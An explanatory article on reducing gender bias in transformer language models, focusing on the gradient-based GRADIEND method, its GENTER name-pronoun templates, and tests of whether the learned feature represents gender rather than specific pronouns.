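# Reducing gender bias in transformer models with monosemantic features

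## What gender bias in a language model is and what a monosemantic feature would be

Gender bias in a language model is a tendency to link gender with jobs, traits or treatment when nothing in the text justifies the link. A standard example is a model that continues "The nurse said that" with "she" far more often than with "he". Researchers have tried to reduce this bias for about a decade, first in simple word vectors and then in whole models. Some look inside the network for a feature, which is a direction or unit that represents some property of the input. Ideally, the feature would be monosemantic, meaning that it would represent only gender, so an engineer could change it without changing the rest of the model.

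### How a transformer predicts a word

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text, so the vector at a blank can receive information from a name five words earlier. A feed-forward block then transforms each vector separately. The last step converts the final vector at a position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

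BERT, which Google released in 2018, predicts missing words from the text on both sides of them. In "The ___ examined the farmer for injuries because she was caring", the later "she" can therefore affect what BERT puts in the blank. OpenAI's GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA models predict the next token using only the text before it. All of these models are small and old compared with those of late 2026, but their weights are public, and most of the methods below require access to them.

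Weights are the numbers in a network that are set during training and then stay the same from one input to the next. The smaller version of BERT has about 110 million of them. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input, and a neuron is a unit that outputs one activation.

A gradient belongs to a particular prediction. Drechsel and Herbold (2025), in *GRADIEND*, use the sentence "Alice explained the vision as best ___ could", where the expected word is "she". The training loss for that word is L = −log p(she), which is large when the model gives "she" a low probability. The gradient lists, for every weight w₁ to wₙ, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose a little:

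∇L = (∂L/∂w₁, …, ∂L/∂wₙ)

Training changes each weight by a small step with the opposite sign to its entry in this list. The gradient for "she" therefore shows which weights affect the choice of pronoun, but it also reflects everything else in the sentence that affects the prediction.

### Gender bias and factual gender

In "Alice said that she", the name determines the pronoun, at least by convention. Nothing in "The nurse said that" determines the next pronoun, so a model that strongly expects "she" is relying on the words that appeared near "nurse" in its training text. Factual gender is gender that the text itself determines. *Don't Forget About Pronouns* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2022) includes in this the gender of words like "he" and "girl", and the gender that a neutral noun takes on when a pronoun elsewhere refers to it. The same noun can therefore carry both factual gender and a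 stereotype. For example, once a story has called its nurse "he", the model should continue with "he", whatever the stereotype.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) quantify the contrast in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. In their worked example, the model follows "The nurse said that" with "she" with a probability of about 22.4% and "he" with 3.1%, and the rest goes to other words. They divide the probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun by that of the stereotypical one, which gives 3.1/22.4 ≈ 0.14, where 1 would be balance. When they replace "nurse" with "man", "he" gets 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" is about 13.1. This second ratio should not be corrected, because a model that gave both pronouns equal probability after "The man said that" would have lost some of its knowledge of English.

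A language model's association of nurses with women may partly reflect the labour market, since most nurses are women. But van der Wal's doctoral thesis, *Taking a Step Back* (2026), argues that training text over-represents some voices and carries historical inequities, and that a widely used model also helps shape what people take to be normal. Models don't match the labour market exactly, either. Limisiewicz and Mareček compared the gender leanings of three models with US labour statistics and found that "salesperson", a mostly male job in the statistics, leaned female in two of them. I would not make much of this case, because the lean was slight (−0.056 on a logarithmic scale where "housekeeper" scored −2.009) and the other strongly skewed job names classed as male or female in the statistics leaned the expected way.

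Even an accurate average would be a poor guide to one applicant, and Limisiewicz and Mareček worry about software that matches CVs to job offers. Translation shows a milder form of the effect. Hungarian has a single pronoun, "ő", for "he" and "she", and in van der Wal's example a translation system renders "Ő nővér" as "She is a nurse" and "Ő tudós" as "He is a scientist".

Factual gender, by contrast, is information a model needs. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) gives the example of answering "Who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize?", and notes that German, Czech and Russian mark gender far more often than English does. Debiasing a model is difficult because bias and factual gender affect the output through the same two numbers, the probabilities of "he" and "she". Moving those probabilities closer together everywhere would correct the bias in the sentence about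 the nurse but make the model less accurate on the one about Alice.

Most of this research treats gender as having two values. Vig and colleagues add some experiments with singular "they", and Drechsel and Herbold acknowledge that treating gender as binary is a simplification.

### Why neurons mix concepts, and what a clean feature would offer

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a neuron that might fire for city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names. The best-known real case is a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The simplest way to reduce gender bias would be to find a neuron that responds to gender and turn it down, but if that neuron is polysemantic, this can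 damage the other concepts it responds to.

The usual explanation is superposition, which a team at Anthropic studied in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). When a network needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons, each concept gets a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron, and these directions cannot all be at right angles to one another.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with colours. Two neurons span a plane, in which red can be (1, 0) and blue (0, 1), with purple as their sum. A third independent colour cannot be at right angles to both red and blue. One solution is to space three colour directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). The first neuron then takes a non-zero value for all three colours, which makes it polysemantic.

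The dot product of the activations with a colour's direction measures how much of that colour is present. If only red is present, the result is 1 for red and −½ for the other two, and the network can discard the −½ values by cutting off negatives. If two colours are present, each gives 1 − ½ = ½ instead of 1. This interference does little harm when few concepts are active at once, as is normally the case in text. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that rare concepts are the natural candidates for this kind of sharing, while frequent ones may need directions with less interference. Gender comes up constantly in English, so it has a fair chance of having such a direction.

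The same geometry explains the appeal of a monosemantic feature. Let v be a feature's direction, scaled to length 1, and x the activations. Deleting the feature means subtracting its share:

x′ = x − (v · x)v

If every other concept lies at right angles to v, the subtraction leaves them unchanged. The colours in the crowded plane are not at right angles, so deleting red from an input that contains only the second colour lowers that colour's reading from 1 to ¾, although there was no red to remove. A debiasing method that acts on a mixed feature similarly damages grammar, facts or anything else that shares the direction.

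Even a monosemantic gender feature would respond to both Alice and the nurse, because both involve gender. Deleting it would leave information unrelated to gender intact, but would remove factual information about gender along with the stereotype. Separating the two requires either a narrower feature or a carefully limited change.

Researchers again disagree about how much neurons mix concepts. In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic examples of this mixing. Cammarata counted a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of these "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, found in *Neurons as an Interpretable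 Basis* that most neurons have a single or dominant role, but some are genuinely polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, though a neuron could still have different functions on different inputs. In a reply to Goodfire, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep per token to predict almost as well as before. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

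Even if every neuron were monosemantic, that would not guarantee a gender neuron, since a concept can be spread over many neurons. The evidence suggests that gender is encoded compactly but in more than one unit, so the search is for a combination of neurons or weights. Vig and colleagues found much of the bias effect in a small part of the network. Limisiewicz and Mareček rotated the coordinates of three models for this purpose and located bias in 18 to 80 dimensions, out of totals between 256 and 1,024. The layer also matters. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) found that gender information in BERT and similar models weakens through the earlier layers and is strongest in the last.

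### Two routes to a gender feature

The older route starts from activations. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues (Transformer Circuits Thread) trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a model's activations from a large set of units, only a few of which are active at once. Those units were more monosemantic than the model's own neurons. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues scaled the method up to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and identified a feature for awareness of gender bias.

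Drechsel and Herbold start from gradients instead. Their method, GRADIEND (short for Gradient Encoder Decoder), compresses a model's gradients into one number that tracks gender, then expands that number into a change to the weights. They object that sparse autoencoders require learning a great many features and then searching them, with no assurance that the desired one is there. Autoencoders also usually cover a single layer, and acting on their features means correcting activations while the model runs. GRADIEND fixes its target in advance and can change weights in every layer. Fixing the target makes it likely that the number relates to gender, but a number that separates "she" from "he" could also track other things, so whether it tracks only gender must be tested separately.

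### The older methods

Drechsel and Herbold compare GRADIEND with seven earlier methods, two of which change the weights. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) swaps gendered words such as "he" and "she" throughout a training corpus and trains the model on the result. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) tests CDA both as 50,000 extra training steps and as training from scratch. Dropout, a common guard against overfitting, switches off a random share of activations during training. Using a higher share than usual also weakens gendered associations.

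The effects of dropout and CDA vary from test to test. *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020) reports results for the larger BERT. On a test of which person a pronoun refers to, dropout cut the gendered correlation from 0.37 to 0.10 and CDA cut it to 0.25, but dropout also lowered the score on the task itself from 0.93 to 0.88. On a sentence-similarity test, dropout cut the correlation from 0.56 to 0.43 and CDA cut it to 0.06, though the CDA figure had a wide margin of error. Neither method helped on a test with biographies. Less biased outputs also don't prove that the model encodes less gender information. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found that debiasing sometimes reduced bias in the outputs while increasing the gender information in the internal representations.

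Four methods leave the weights alone and correct the model's representations, the vectors it computes for words or sentences. All four remove directions, much as in the subtraction above:

- Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats the process with a new classifier.
- RLACE, a successor to INLP, searches for a small set of directions whose removal does most to defeat a linear classifier.
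- LEACE computes the smallest change, in the least-squares sense, that leaves the vectors with no linear correlation with gender. In symbols, it minimises E‖PX − X‖² subject to Cov(PX, Z) = 0, where X is the vector, Z is gender and P is the correction.
- SentDebias builds pairs of sentences that differ only in their gendered words, estimates the gender directions from the pairs, and subtracts them from sentence vectors.

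SelfDebias corrects only the model's output. It runs the model with and without a prefix that encourages bias, then lowers the probability of words that the prefix made more likely. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) notes that this doesn't change the model's weights or representations, so it doesn't help when someone uses the model's internal vectors for another task.

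Van der Wal observes that methods which alter activations have to intervene every time the model runs, and that it is not obvious which activations they should alter, since one may not want to remove gender from every word. A weight edit is stored in the model and needs no extra code. Some activation corrections can be converted into weight edits. If a linear correction P follows a linear layer S, it can be multiplied into that layer's weights, because P(Sx) = (PS)x. Limisiewicz and colleagues use this to turn LEACE, originally a correction to representations, into a lasting change to the weights.

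## Learning one gender feature from a model's gradients

GRADIEND compresses each gradient into a single number, the feature value h. For h to track gender, Drechsel and Herbold need thousands of gradients that differ in gender and in as little else as possible, so much of their work went into the sentences that produce the gradients.

### Sentences in which only the name settles the pronoun

The sentences come from templates with a gap for a first name and a gap for a pronoun, such as "[NAME] explained the vision as best [PRONOUN] could". The pronoun should match the name, so "Alice" takes "she" and "Bob" takes "he". Drechsel and Herbold call the collection GENTER (Gender Name Templates with Pronouns).

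They started with 133,910 names from a public dataset drawn from government records in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, and kept the 1,697 with a count of at least 20,000. They removed 67 that were common for both genders, such as Skyler and Billie, because these don't determine the pronoun. They then checked the remaining 1,630 by hand and removed 232 that have another meaning, including April, Florence, Drew and Mercedes. The gradient for a sentence about April, for example, could reflect what the model has learned about months. They also removed Henry, because the henry is a unit of inductance. This left 1,398 names, all common in English-speaking countries.

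A second, much looser list has 37,425 names, including doubtful ones. It is used in GENTER to detect any other person in a sentence.

The templates come from BookCorpus, a large collection of fiction, where characters mostly go by their first names. Wikipedia was less suitable because it mentions so many famous people. In a template such as "[NAME] Jackson was a musician", the model's learned associations with Michael Jackson would affect its pronoun prediction, along with the name in the gap.

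Each sentence had to have at least 50 characters and exactly one name from the strict list, with the matching pronoun somewhere after it. Further rules excluded other clues to gender. Drechsel and Herbold say they wanted the pronoun to be the only gendered difference between the two versions of a sentence. The reasons below follow from that aim, and the examples are invented.

| Ground for exclusion | Example | Problem |
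|---|---|---|
| Another first name | "Alice told Bob that she was late" | With "Tom" in place of "Alice", "he" could mean Tom or Bob |
| Pronoun before the name | "When she got home, Alice sat down" | GPT-2 and LLaMA use only the text before the gap, where there is no name yet |
| The other pronoun | "Alice smiled when he said she had won" | A second person competes for the gap |
| "Her", "his", "him", "hers", "herself" or "himself" | "Alice took her coat because she was cold" | "Her" reveals the gender without the name |
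| A gendered noun, from a list of 2,421 | "Alice was an actress before she retired" | "Actress" reveals the gender without the name |

These rules left 83,772 sentences. Word lists cannot catch every gender clue, so Drechsel and Herbold also filtered the sentences with a BERT model. They put 50 female and 50 male names into each template and kept it only if BERT ranked the correct pronoun first every time. For example, if a template described someone whose dress tears, BERT might rank "she" first even after "Thomas", and that one mistake would remove the template. About a third of the sentences, 27,031, passed.

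In GENTER, the name always determines the pronoun, so GRADIEND learns only from factual gender. No template tests which pronoun the model associates with "nurse". Using the resulting feature to reduce bias therefore depends on the assumption that the model links "nurse" with "she" through many of the same weights that link "Alice" with "she".

aieng-lab's *GENTER (GEnder Name TEmplates with pRonouns)*, the dataset's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, adds two practical points. (aieng-lab is the name under which Drechsel and Herbold's group publishes its data and code.) The group has no right to republish BookCorpus, so the page supplies only the positions of the sentences, with their names and pronouns, and a script rebuilds the templates from a copy of the corpus. BookCorpus is also entirely in lower case, which makes the templates somewhat unlike ordinary text for models that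 distinguish capital letters.

### Looser data for race and religion

Drechsel and Herbold also trained GRADIEND on race and religion, with far fewer controls. They took Wikipedia sentences that contained a word from a fixed list, blanked out the word and used its counterpart for another group as the alternative. One set of counterparts is "church", "synagogue" and "mosque", and another is "Asia", "Africa" and "Europe". The datasets range from 4,043 sentences for Muslim terms to 20,152 for White ones.

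One of their examples is "Cathedrals of the Roman Catholic [MASK] in Switzerland". The surrounding words determine the answer, and "Mosque" would make the sentence nonsensical, whereas "he" after "Alice" is at least grammatical. The gradient for "Mosque" therefore reflects the clash with "Cathedrals" and "Catholic" as well as the change of religion. Nobody checked what the listed words meant in context either, so "Christian" could be a man's first name and "black" a colour.

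Debiasing worked less well for race and religion than for gender, which Drechsel and Herbold attribute partly to noisier data. They conclude that uncontrolled data are good enough to identify a feature, but recommend strict controls when using that feature to modify a model. Their experiments don't isolate the effect of the filters, since the gender data also differ from the race and religion data in source, size and choice of words. The natural comparison would have been a GRADIEND trained on unfiltered "he" and "she" sentences.

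### Subtracting one gradient from the other

For each sentence, Drechsel and Herbold compute two gradients. In "Alice explained the vision as best ___ could", the factual gradient g is the one for the correct word, "she". The counterfactual gradient g′ is the one for "he" in the same gap. (Their papers also call this second gradient "orthogonal" or "alternative".) GRADIEND has to learn the difference:

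d = g − g′

When the sentence is about Bob, "he" is the factual word and "she" is the counterfactual one, so the order of subtraction reverses and d roughly changes sign.

A little algebra shows what the subtraction removes. A language model gives every word w in its vocabulary a score z_w, and turns the scores into probabilities by dividing e^(z_w) by the sum of these terms over the whole vocabulary. The loss for "she", −log p(she), is then:

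L(she) = −z_she + log Σ e^(z_w)

The loss for "he" has the same second term, which therefore cancels:

L(she) − L(he) = z_he − z_she

So d is the gradient of the difference between the scores of "she" and "he". Suppose some weight helps the model recognise that a pronoun belongs after "as best". Raising it would increase both scores by the same amount, so its entry in d is 0, although its entries in g and g′ may both be large. Any weight that affects only the scores of other words also has an entry of 0 in d.

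The remaining signal reflects every difference between the words "she" and "he", including differences other than gender, such as how often they occur and which phrases they typically appear in. The filters cannot remove these other differences because every template uses the same two words. Training on more pairs, such as "woman" and "man", might help, and Drechsel and Herbold suggest it as future work.

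### The encoder and the decoder

GRADIEND has two parts. The encoder turns the factual gradient into the feature value:

h = tanh(W_e · g + b_e)

W_e is a list of n numbers, one for each language model weight that GRADIEND covers. The encoder multiplies each entry of the gradient by the corresponding entry of W_e, sums the products and adds a constant, b_e. The function tanh then maps the total to a value between −1 and +1. Large positive totals end up close to +1, large negative ones close to −1, and 0 stays at 0.

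The decoder expands h into a list of n numbers again:

dec(h) = h · W_d + b_d

W_d and b_d each have n entries. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the squared error between the decoder's output and the gradient difference:

loss = ‖h · W_d + b_d − d‖²

The lists W_e, W_d and b_d have n entries each and b_e is a single number, so GRADIEND has 3n + 1 parameters, about three times as many as the model it is meant to explain.

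The decoder equation in Drechsel and Herbold's paper ends with the factual gradient instead of the difference. This appears to be a slip, because the paper sets the difference as the target just before. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold, 2026), which uses the same method to study German articles, writes out the loss with the difference as the target.

The decoder's structure makes h stand for gender, although nothing in the loss specifies this. As h varies, the output moves along a straight line through b_d in the direction of W_d. The targets form two groups, one for sentences about women and one for sentences about men, which point in roughly opposite directions. The line that comes closest to all the targets runs from one group to the other, so h is most useful when it encodes the position along that line. Smaller differences between sentences don't fit on the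 line, so the decoder averages over them.

Drechsel and Herbold describe this as unsupervised learning, which is accurate for the loss. However, they fix the contrast beforehand by choosing "she" and "he", and they use the labels "female" and "male" to choose which version of the trained network to keep. Either gender can end up at +1 by chance, so they flip the sign afterwards if needed to make female positive.

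An earlier title of the paper, still used in the citation on aieng-lab's GENTER page, was *GRADIEND: Monosemantic Feature Learning within Neural Networks Applied to Gender Debiasing of Transformer Models*. The published title drops the word "monosemantic". The equations don't guarantee that the learned feature is monosemantic, since W_e · g adds up contributions from every weight.

### An example with three weights

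Suppose that a language model had only three weights, and that the gap in the sentence about Alice produced these gradients:

- for "she": g = (0.8, 0.1, 0.3)
- for "he": g′ = (−0.6, 0.1, 0.3)

The difference is d = (1.4, 0, 0). The second and third weights affect both words equally, so only the first affects the choice between them.

With W_e = (3, 0, 0) and b_e = 0, the encoder computes 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 for "she", and tanh(2.4) is about 0.98. For a sentence about Bob, "he" becomes the factual word. If the two gradients otherwise stay the same, the encoder computes 3 × (−0.6) = −1.8, and tanh(−1.8) is about −0.95. The target is now (−1.4, 0, 0).

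With W_d = (1.4, 0, 0) and b_d = 0, the first entry of the decoder's output is about 1.38 for Alice and −1.33 for Bob. Both are slightly too small in magnitude, by different amounts. Raising the first entry of W_d to about 1.45 and setting the first entry of b_d to about −0.03 corrects both outputs. The offset b_d compensates for the two feature values not being exact opposites.

The match is not automatic. With a poor encoder such as W_e = (0, 0, 3), the total is 0.9 for both sentences because the third entry is the same in both gradients, so h is about 0.72 each time. The decoder then returns the same list for Alice and Bob. The error is lowest when that list is all zeros, halfway between the two targets, but this still leaves a squared error of 1.96 on every sentence. Training can reduce this error only by moving weight in W_e from the third entry to the first.

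Real gradients are much less tidy. They have more than a hundred million entries for the smaller BERT, few of these are exactly zero in the difference, and they vary from sentence to sentence. But the principle is the same. Drechsel and Herbold also use the finished W_d directly, multiplying it by a chosen h and an edit strength and adding the result to the model's weights.

### Training and its cost

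Drechsel and Herbold trained GRADIEND on seven base models: two sizes of BERT, its relatives DistilBERT and RoBERTa, GPT-2, and two versions of LLaMA 3.2 with about 3 billion parameters, one tuned to follow instructions. For GPT-2 and LLaMA, they cut each sentence off at the gap, so the model had to predict the word after "Alice explained the vision as best". They also prompted the instruction-tuned LLaMA to return only the next word.

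They included the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, and the attention and feed-forward weights of every layer. They left out the prediction head, which converts the final vector into word probabilities. Otherwise GRADIEND might have learned to make "he" and "she" more or less likely at that last step, without changing how the rest of the model represents gender.

Each training step uses a batch of 32 filled-in sentences, all with the same target gender, and computes both gradients for the batch. Different names fill the same template, so the pooled gradient depends less on what the model associates with any one name. GRADIEND trained for 23,653 steps, the number of templates in the training split, so it apparently went through them once. For race and religion, Drechsel and Herbold used only 2,500 steps.

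The standard software draws a layer's initial weights from a range of ±1/√m, where m is the layer's number of inputs. The encoder has n inputs, which gives a range of about ±0.0001 for the smaller BERT. The decoder has one input, h, so its initial weights would range from −1 to +1, far larger than the gradient values it has to reproduce. Drechsel and Herbold therefore gave the decoder the same range as the encoder and found that this improved training. The current code, documented in aieng-lab's *GradiendModel*, also scales the decoder's starting values to the encoder's.

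Training took from 3.5 hours for DistilBERT to 24 hours for the instruction-tuned LLaMA. The smaller models each needed one Nvidia A100 with 80 GB of memory, while each LLaMA run used three. LLaMA needed more memory because GRADIEND has 3n + 1 parameters for a model with n weights, or about 9.6 billion for a model with 3.2 billion weights. At four bytes each, these parameters take up about 38 GB, and the optimiser stores two more numbers for each parameter.

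Checking progress during training also takes considerable time and storage. Every 250 steps, Drechsel and Herbold computed how well h correlated with gender on sentences reserved for validation, and they kept the best version. To save time, they calculated the gradients for these sentences in advance, but each gradient is as large as the model. For the smaller BERT, the gradients took up about 270 GB, although the validation split contains only 2.5% of GENTER. For the LLaMA models, Drechsel and Herbold used 5% of that split, or about 34 templates, which is a small sample for choosing between versions of a network with billions of parameters.

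The check also covers only the encoder. A version whose h separates the genders well may not have the most useful W_d, and Drechsel and Herbold acknowledge that the decoder is harder to evaluate.

### Runs that fail to separate the genders

In some training runs, the encoder assigns the same value, either +1 or −1, to both female and male sentences. The first few training steps determine whether this happens. Drechsel and Herbold encountered the problem mostly with RoBERTa and occasionally with other models, depending on the learning rate and the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the data.

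They leave the cause to future research, but the shape of tanh may explain it. In the three-weight example, suppose an early step produced W_e = (0.1, 0, 10). The totals would be 3.08 for "she" and 2.94 for "he", giving h values of about 0.996 and 0.994. Tanh is almost flat there, with a slope of about 0.01, so small changes to W_e hardly affect the loss. A run that starts this way may struggle to return to the region where the two genders receive clearly different values.

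To address this, they trained three times per base model with different seeds and kept the run whose h correlated best with gender on the validation sentences. The published comparison of these runs uses female, male and neutral words, for which a perfect encoder would give +1, −1 and 0. For the smaller BERT, the correlations were 0.71, 0.08 and 0.71, and the second run was the only clear failure among all 21. For GPT-2 and the LLaMA models, each model's three correlations agreed to within 0.002.

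Choosing the best of three runs is reasonable for someone who wants a working feature, as long as failures are easy to recognise, and a correlation of 0.08 is clearly a failure. Training three times triples the training time, to about three days for the largest model. The published results also describe selected runs, so a single attempt on the smaller BERT could turn out much worse. For race and religion, Drechsel and Herbold trained only once per pair of groups.

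### The Python package

The original code was written for one set of experiments. *The GRADIEND Python Package* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) turns it into a general tool. They presented the tool at the EMNLP conference in October 2026 and released version 0.3.0 under an open-source licence on 20 November.

A user chooses two classes and lists the words in each. In the package paper's main example, one class contains the singular pronouns "he", "she" and "it", and the other contains the plural "they". The package searches a corpus such as Wikipedia for sentences with these words, blanks out the words, and collects a second set of sentences without them for neutral testing. It then trains GRADIEND, checks whether h separates the classes, tries several edit strengths and saves an altered copy of the language model. Users who have trained several features on the same model can also compare them,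 for instance by counting how many of the 1,000 most affected weights the features share.

This is far more convenient than building GENTER, but it lacks GENTER's controls. A search for "he" and "she" in Wikipedia would also return sentences about actresses or Michael Jackson and sentences that mention two people. Repeating the gender experiments still requires the filtered data.

The package also reduces the computing resources needed for training by pruning, which means leaving out weights that seem to have little to do with the feature. Before training, it computes gradients for a small sample, ranks the language model's weights by the average size of their gradients and keeps, for example, the top 10%. GRADIEND then has about 0.3n parameters instead of 3n. After training, the package can rank the remaining weights by the values GRADIEND has learned for them and leave out most of these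 too. The language model keeps all its weights, but an edit can't change the ones that GRADIEND leaves out.

Drechsel and Herbold tested pruning on one German feature, the choice between the masculine and feminine articles for the subject of a sentence. Pruning cut memory use during training to about a third. Training time fell by less, because the full language model still has to produce the gradients. The encoder worked about as well as before unless the pruning was extreme. Keeping 10% of the weights preserved nearly all of the 1,000 most important weights in the unpruned version. A sample of eight was enough to choose which weights to keep.

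Keeping only 1% of the weights preserved at least 90% of the top 1,000 in most settings. aieng-lab's *Tutorial* makes the stronger claim that removing 99% before training typically loses none of the important weights. The test covered one feature and one random seed, and Drechsel and Herbold call the resulting default settings provisional. The figures may not hold for English gender, where the relevant weights may be more spread out.

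The package also automates the repeated runs. By default, it tries up to three seeds and stops once one reaches a correlation of 0.5, according to aieng-lab's *Training Arguments*, although the tutorial gives the threshold as 0.6. This saves time over the original practice of always training three and keeping the best. The threshold would reject a complete failure such as the second BERT run, but the package could also accept a mediocre run when the next seed would have produced a better one. Users can raise the threshold or require several successful runs.

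### A different gradient as input

The most important change since the first paper is the encoder's input. When Drechsel and colleagues applied GRADIEND to the German articles "der", "die", "das" and their other forms, training on the factual gradient was unstable. Language models are often almost certain which article comes next, and when they are right, there is almost nothing to improve, so the factual gradient is close to zero. They therefore used the gradient for the wrong article as input and kept the difference between the two gradients as the target.

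The effect is easy to calculate for an imaginary vocabulary of just two words. If the model gives "she" a probability of 0.99 and "he" 0.01, the algebra above leads to

g = 0.01 d and g′ = −0.99 d

The two gradients lie along the same line, but the counterfactual one is 99 times as long. If an encoder has W_e · d = 3, the factual gradient gives h = tanh(0.03) ≈ 0.03, which is barely distinguishable from the result for a neutral input, while the counterfactual one gives h = tanh(−2.97) ≈ −0.99. For the factual gradient to give a clear signal, the entries of W_e would have to be about a hundred times larger, and sentences on which the model was less certain would then dominate.

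GENTER probably has a mild version of this problem. The BERT judge kept only templates in which BERT ranked the right pronoun first for all 100 names, and similar models will tend to be confident on these templates. The filter therefore makes the factual gradients small as well as cleaning the data, which may have contributed to the failed runs.

The German study added a second safeguard. German has twelve combinations of three genders and four cases, and each GRADIEND concerns only two of them, such as masculine and feminine nouns as the subject of a sentence. For the other ten, Drechsel and colleagues used the correct article as both the factual and the alternative word. The two gradients are then identical, so their difference is zero and GRADIEND learns to output no change for those sentences. The English gender experiments trained only on "he" and "she" gaps, so any tendency of h to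 stay near 0 on other words was not directly trained.

The package now uses the counterfactual gradient as its default input. Examples with a zero difference are optional and excluded by default. Training a gender feature with the default settings therefore differs somewhat from the procedure used for the published gender models, whose encoders all took the factual gradient as input.

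## Testing whether the learned feature represents gender

A trained encoder returns a value h between −1 and +1 for any gradient, even one for a word like "table". If h represents gender, it should separate female from male cases, stay near 0 for words unrelated to gender, and respond to gendered words absent from training. Repeated training runs should also produce similar values.

### Separating "she" from "he"

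Drechsel and Herbold measured separation on GENTER templates and names held out from training. They filled each of about 2,700 templates once with a woman's name and once with a man's, then correlated h with a label of +1 for female and −1 for male. The correlations for the seven models ranged from 0.908 to 1.000, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

The test is easier than these scores suggest. The encoder's input is the gradient for the correct pronoun, so it carries information about that word as well as the sentence. In the two-word vocabulary described above, changing only the target word from "she" to "he" in the sentence about Alice moved h from about 0.03 to −0.99. An encoder could therefore get a perfect score by detecting which pronoun was the target, whatever the language model represents about Alice. Because the name and the pronoun always match in this test, the correlation cannot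 show whether the encoder detects the target pronoun or the gender the model associates with the name.

### Neutral words

For the neutral cases, Drechsel and Herbold used two sets of sentences. One contains the GENTER sentences with a gender-neutral word blanked out instead of the pronoun, as in "Alice explained the ___ as best she could". The other contains sentences without names or gendered words, such as "i really want to see you again, soon if you can". The label is 0 in both sets. With these cases included, the correlation ranges from 0.660 for the larger BERT to 0.984 for GPT-2.

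A score of 0.660 is worse than it sounds. Imagine an encoder that returns +1 for every "she", −1 for every "he", and +1 or −1 at random for every neutral word. If p is the share of pronoun cases in the test, split evenly between the genders, the covariance of h with the labels is p, the variance of the labels is p, and the variance of h is 1. The correlation is then:

r = p / √(p × 1) = √p

The 2025 preprint covered only both BERT models, DistilBERT, and RoBERTa. Its test had about 5,400 pronoun cases and 15,400 neutral ones, so p was about 0.26, and an encoder that couldn't recognise neutral words would still score about 0.51. The larger BERT scored 0.616 in that version.

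The preprint also reports the average absolute value of h. For the larger BERT, this was 0.73 for pronouns, 0.40 for neutral words in GENTER sentences and 0.34 for sentences with no gendered words. For RoBERTa, the averages were 1.00, 0.13 and 0.13. Drechsel and Herbold then classified each case as female if h was at least 0.5, male if it was below −0.5 and neutral otherwise. Averaged over the three classes, the classification was correct for 58% of the larger BERT's cases and 91% of RoBERTa's, compared with 33% for guessing.

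GRADIEND was trained without neutral words, and the encoder's input may make it even harder to keep h near 0 for them. A neutral word to which the model gave a low probability produces a large gradient. If that gradient aligns even slightly with W_e, their dot product can be large enough to push h well away from 0. In their ICLR slides, Drechsel and Herbold say that neutral inputs "remain distinct from the feature classes". That is a fair description of GPT-2 and the LLaMA models, but it somewhat overstates the separation for the two BERTs.

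### Other gendered words

A feature for gender should also work for "mother" and "father". To test this, Drechsel and Herbold built WikiGender, a collection of Wikipedia texts containing "she" or "he", "woman" or "man", "girl" or "boy", "mother" or "father", and "daughter" or "son", with those words blanked out. The texts average about 400 words, compared with 17 in GENTER, and include headings and encyclopedic prose, so the test changes the style of the text as well as the target words. Drechsel and Herbold did not filter out other clues to gender.

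The encoders worked well on the new texts for "she" and "he" in all seven models, so the learned feature doesn't depend on short sentences from novels or on GENTER's strict filters.

For the other four pairs, h still separated female from male words in both BERTs and DistilBERT, but less clearly, with more values near 0. Drechsel and Herbold suggest that this is because few words other than "he" or "she" fit a pronoun gap, while a gap for "woman" could also take "girl" or "person". In GPT-2 and LLaMA, female words tended to get higher values than male ones, but most values were small. The instruction-tuned LLaMA also separated the two groups somewhat, but both shifted towards the male end. These three models see only the text before the gap, which probably explains part of the weak separation.

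RoBERTa was the exception. Its encoder separated "she" from "he" almost perfectly and handled neutral words well, but Drechsel and Herbold conclude that it had learned a narrow feature for those two words instead of a broader one for gender. The larger BERT did poorly on neutral words but transferred reasonably well to new gendered words. Choosing an encoder by its correlation alone would therefore favour RoBERTa's feature. Its narrowness is a serious limitation for GRADIEND's purpose, because bias also affects nouns, names and descriptions.

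Drechsel and Herbold have since tried training on more words, as they had suggested, though for sentiment instead of gender. In the paper on their Python package, they took ten positive and ten negative adjectives from tweets, trained GRADIEND on some of them and tested it on the rest. The encoder separated the unseen words less clearly than the training words, but still visibly. The same design would suit gender well. For example, researchers could train GRADIEND on pronouns and family words and test it on "woman" and "man".

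### Agreement between training runs

The repeated runs also show how stable h is. Drechsel and Herbold calculated the correlation for each run and compared the values that different runs gave to the same inputs. The third column below gives the average difference between these values, which can be at most 2.

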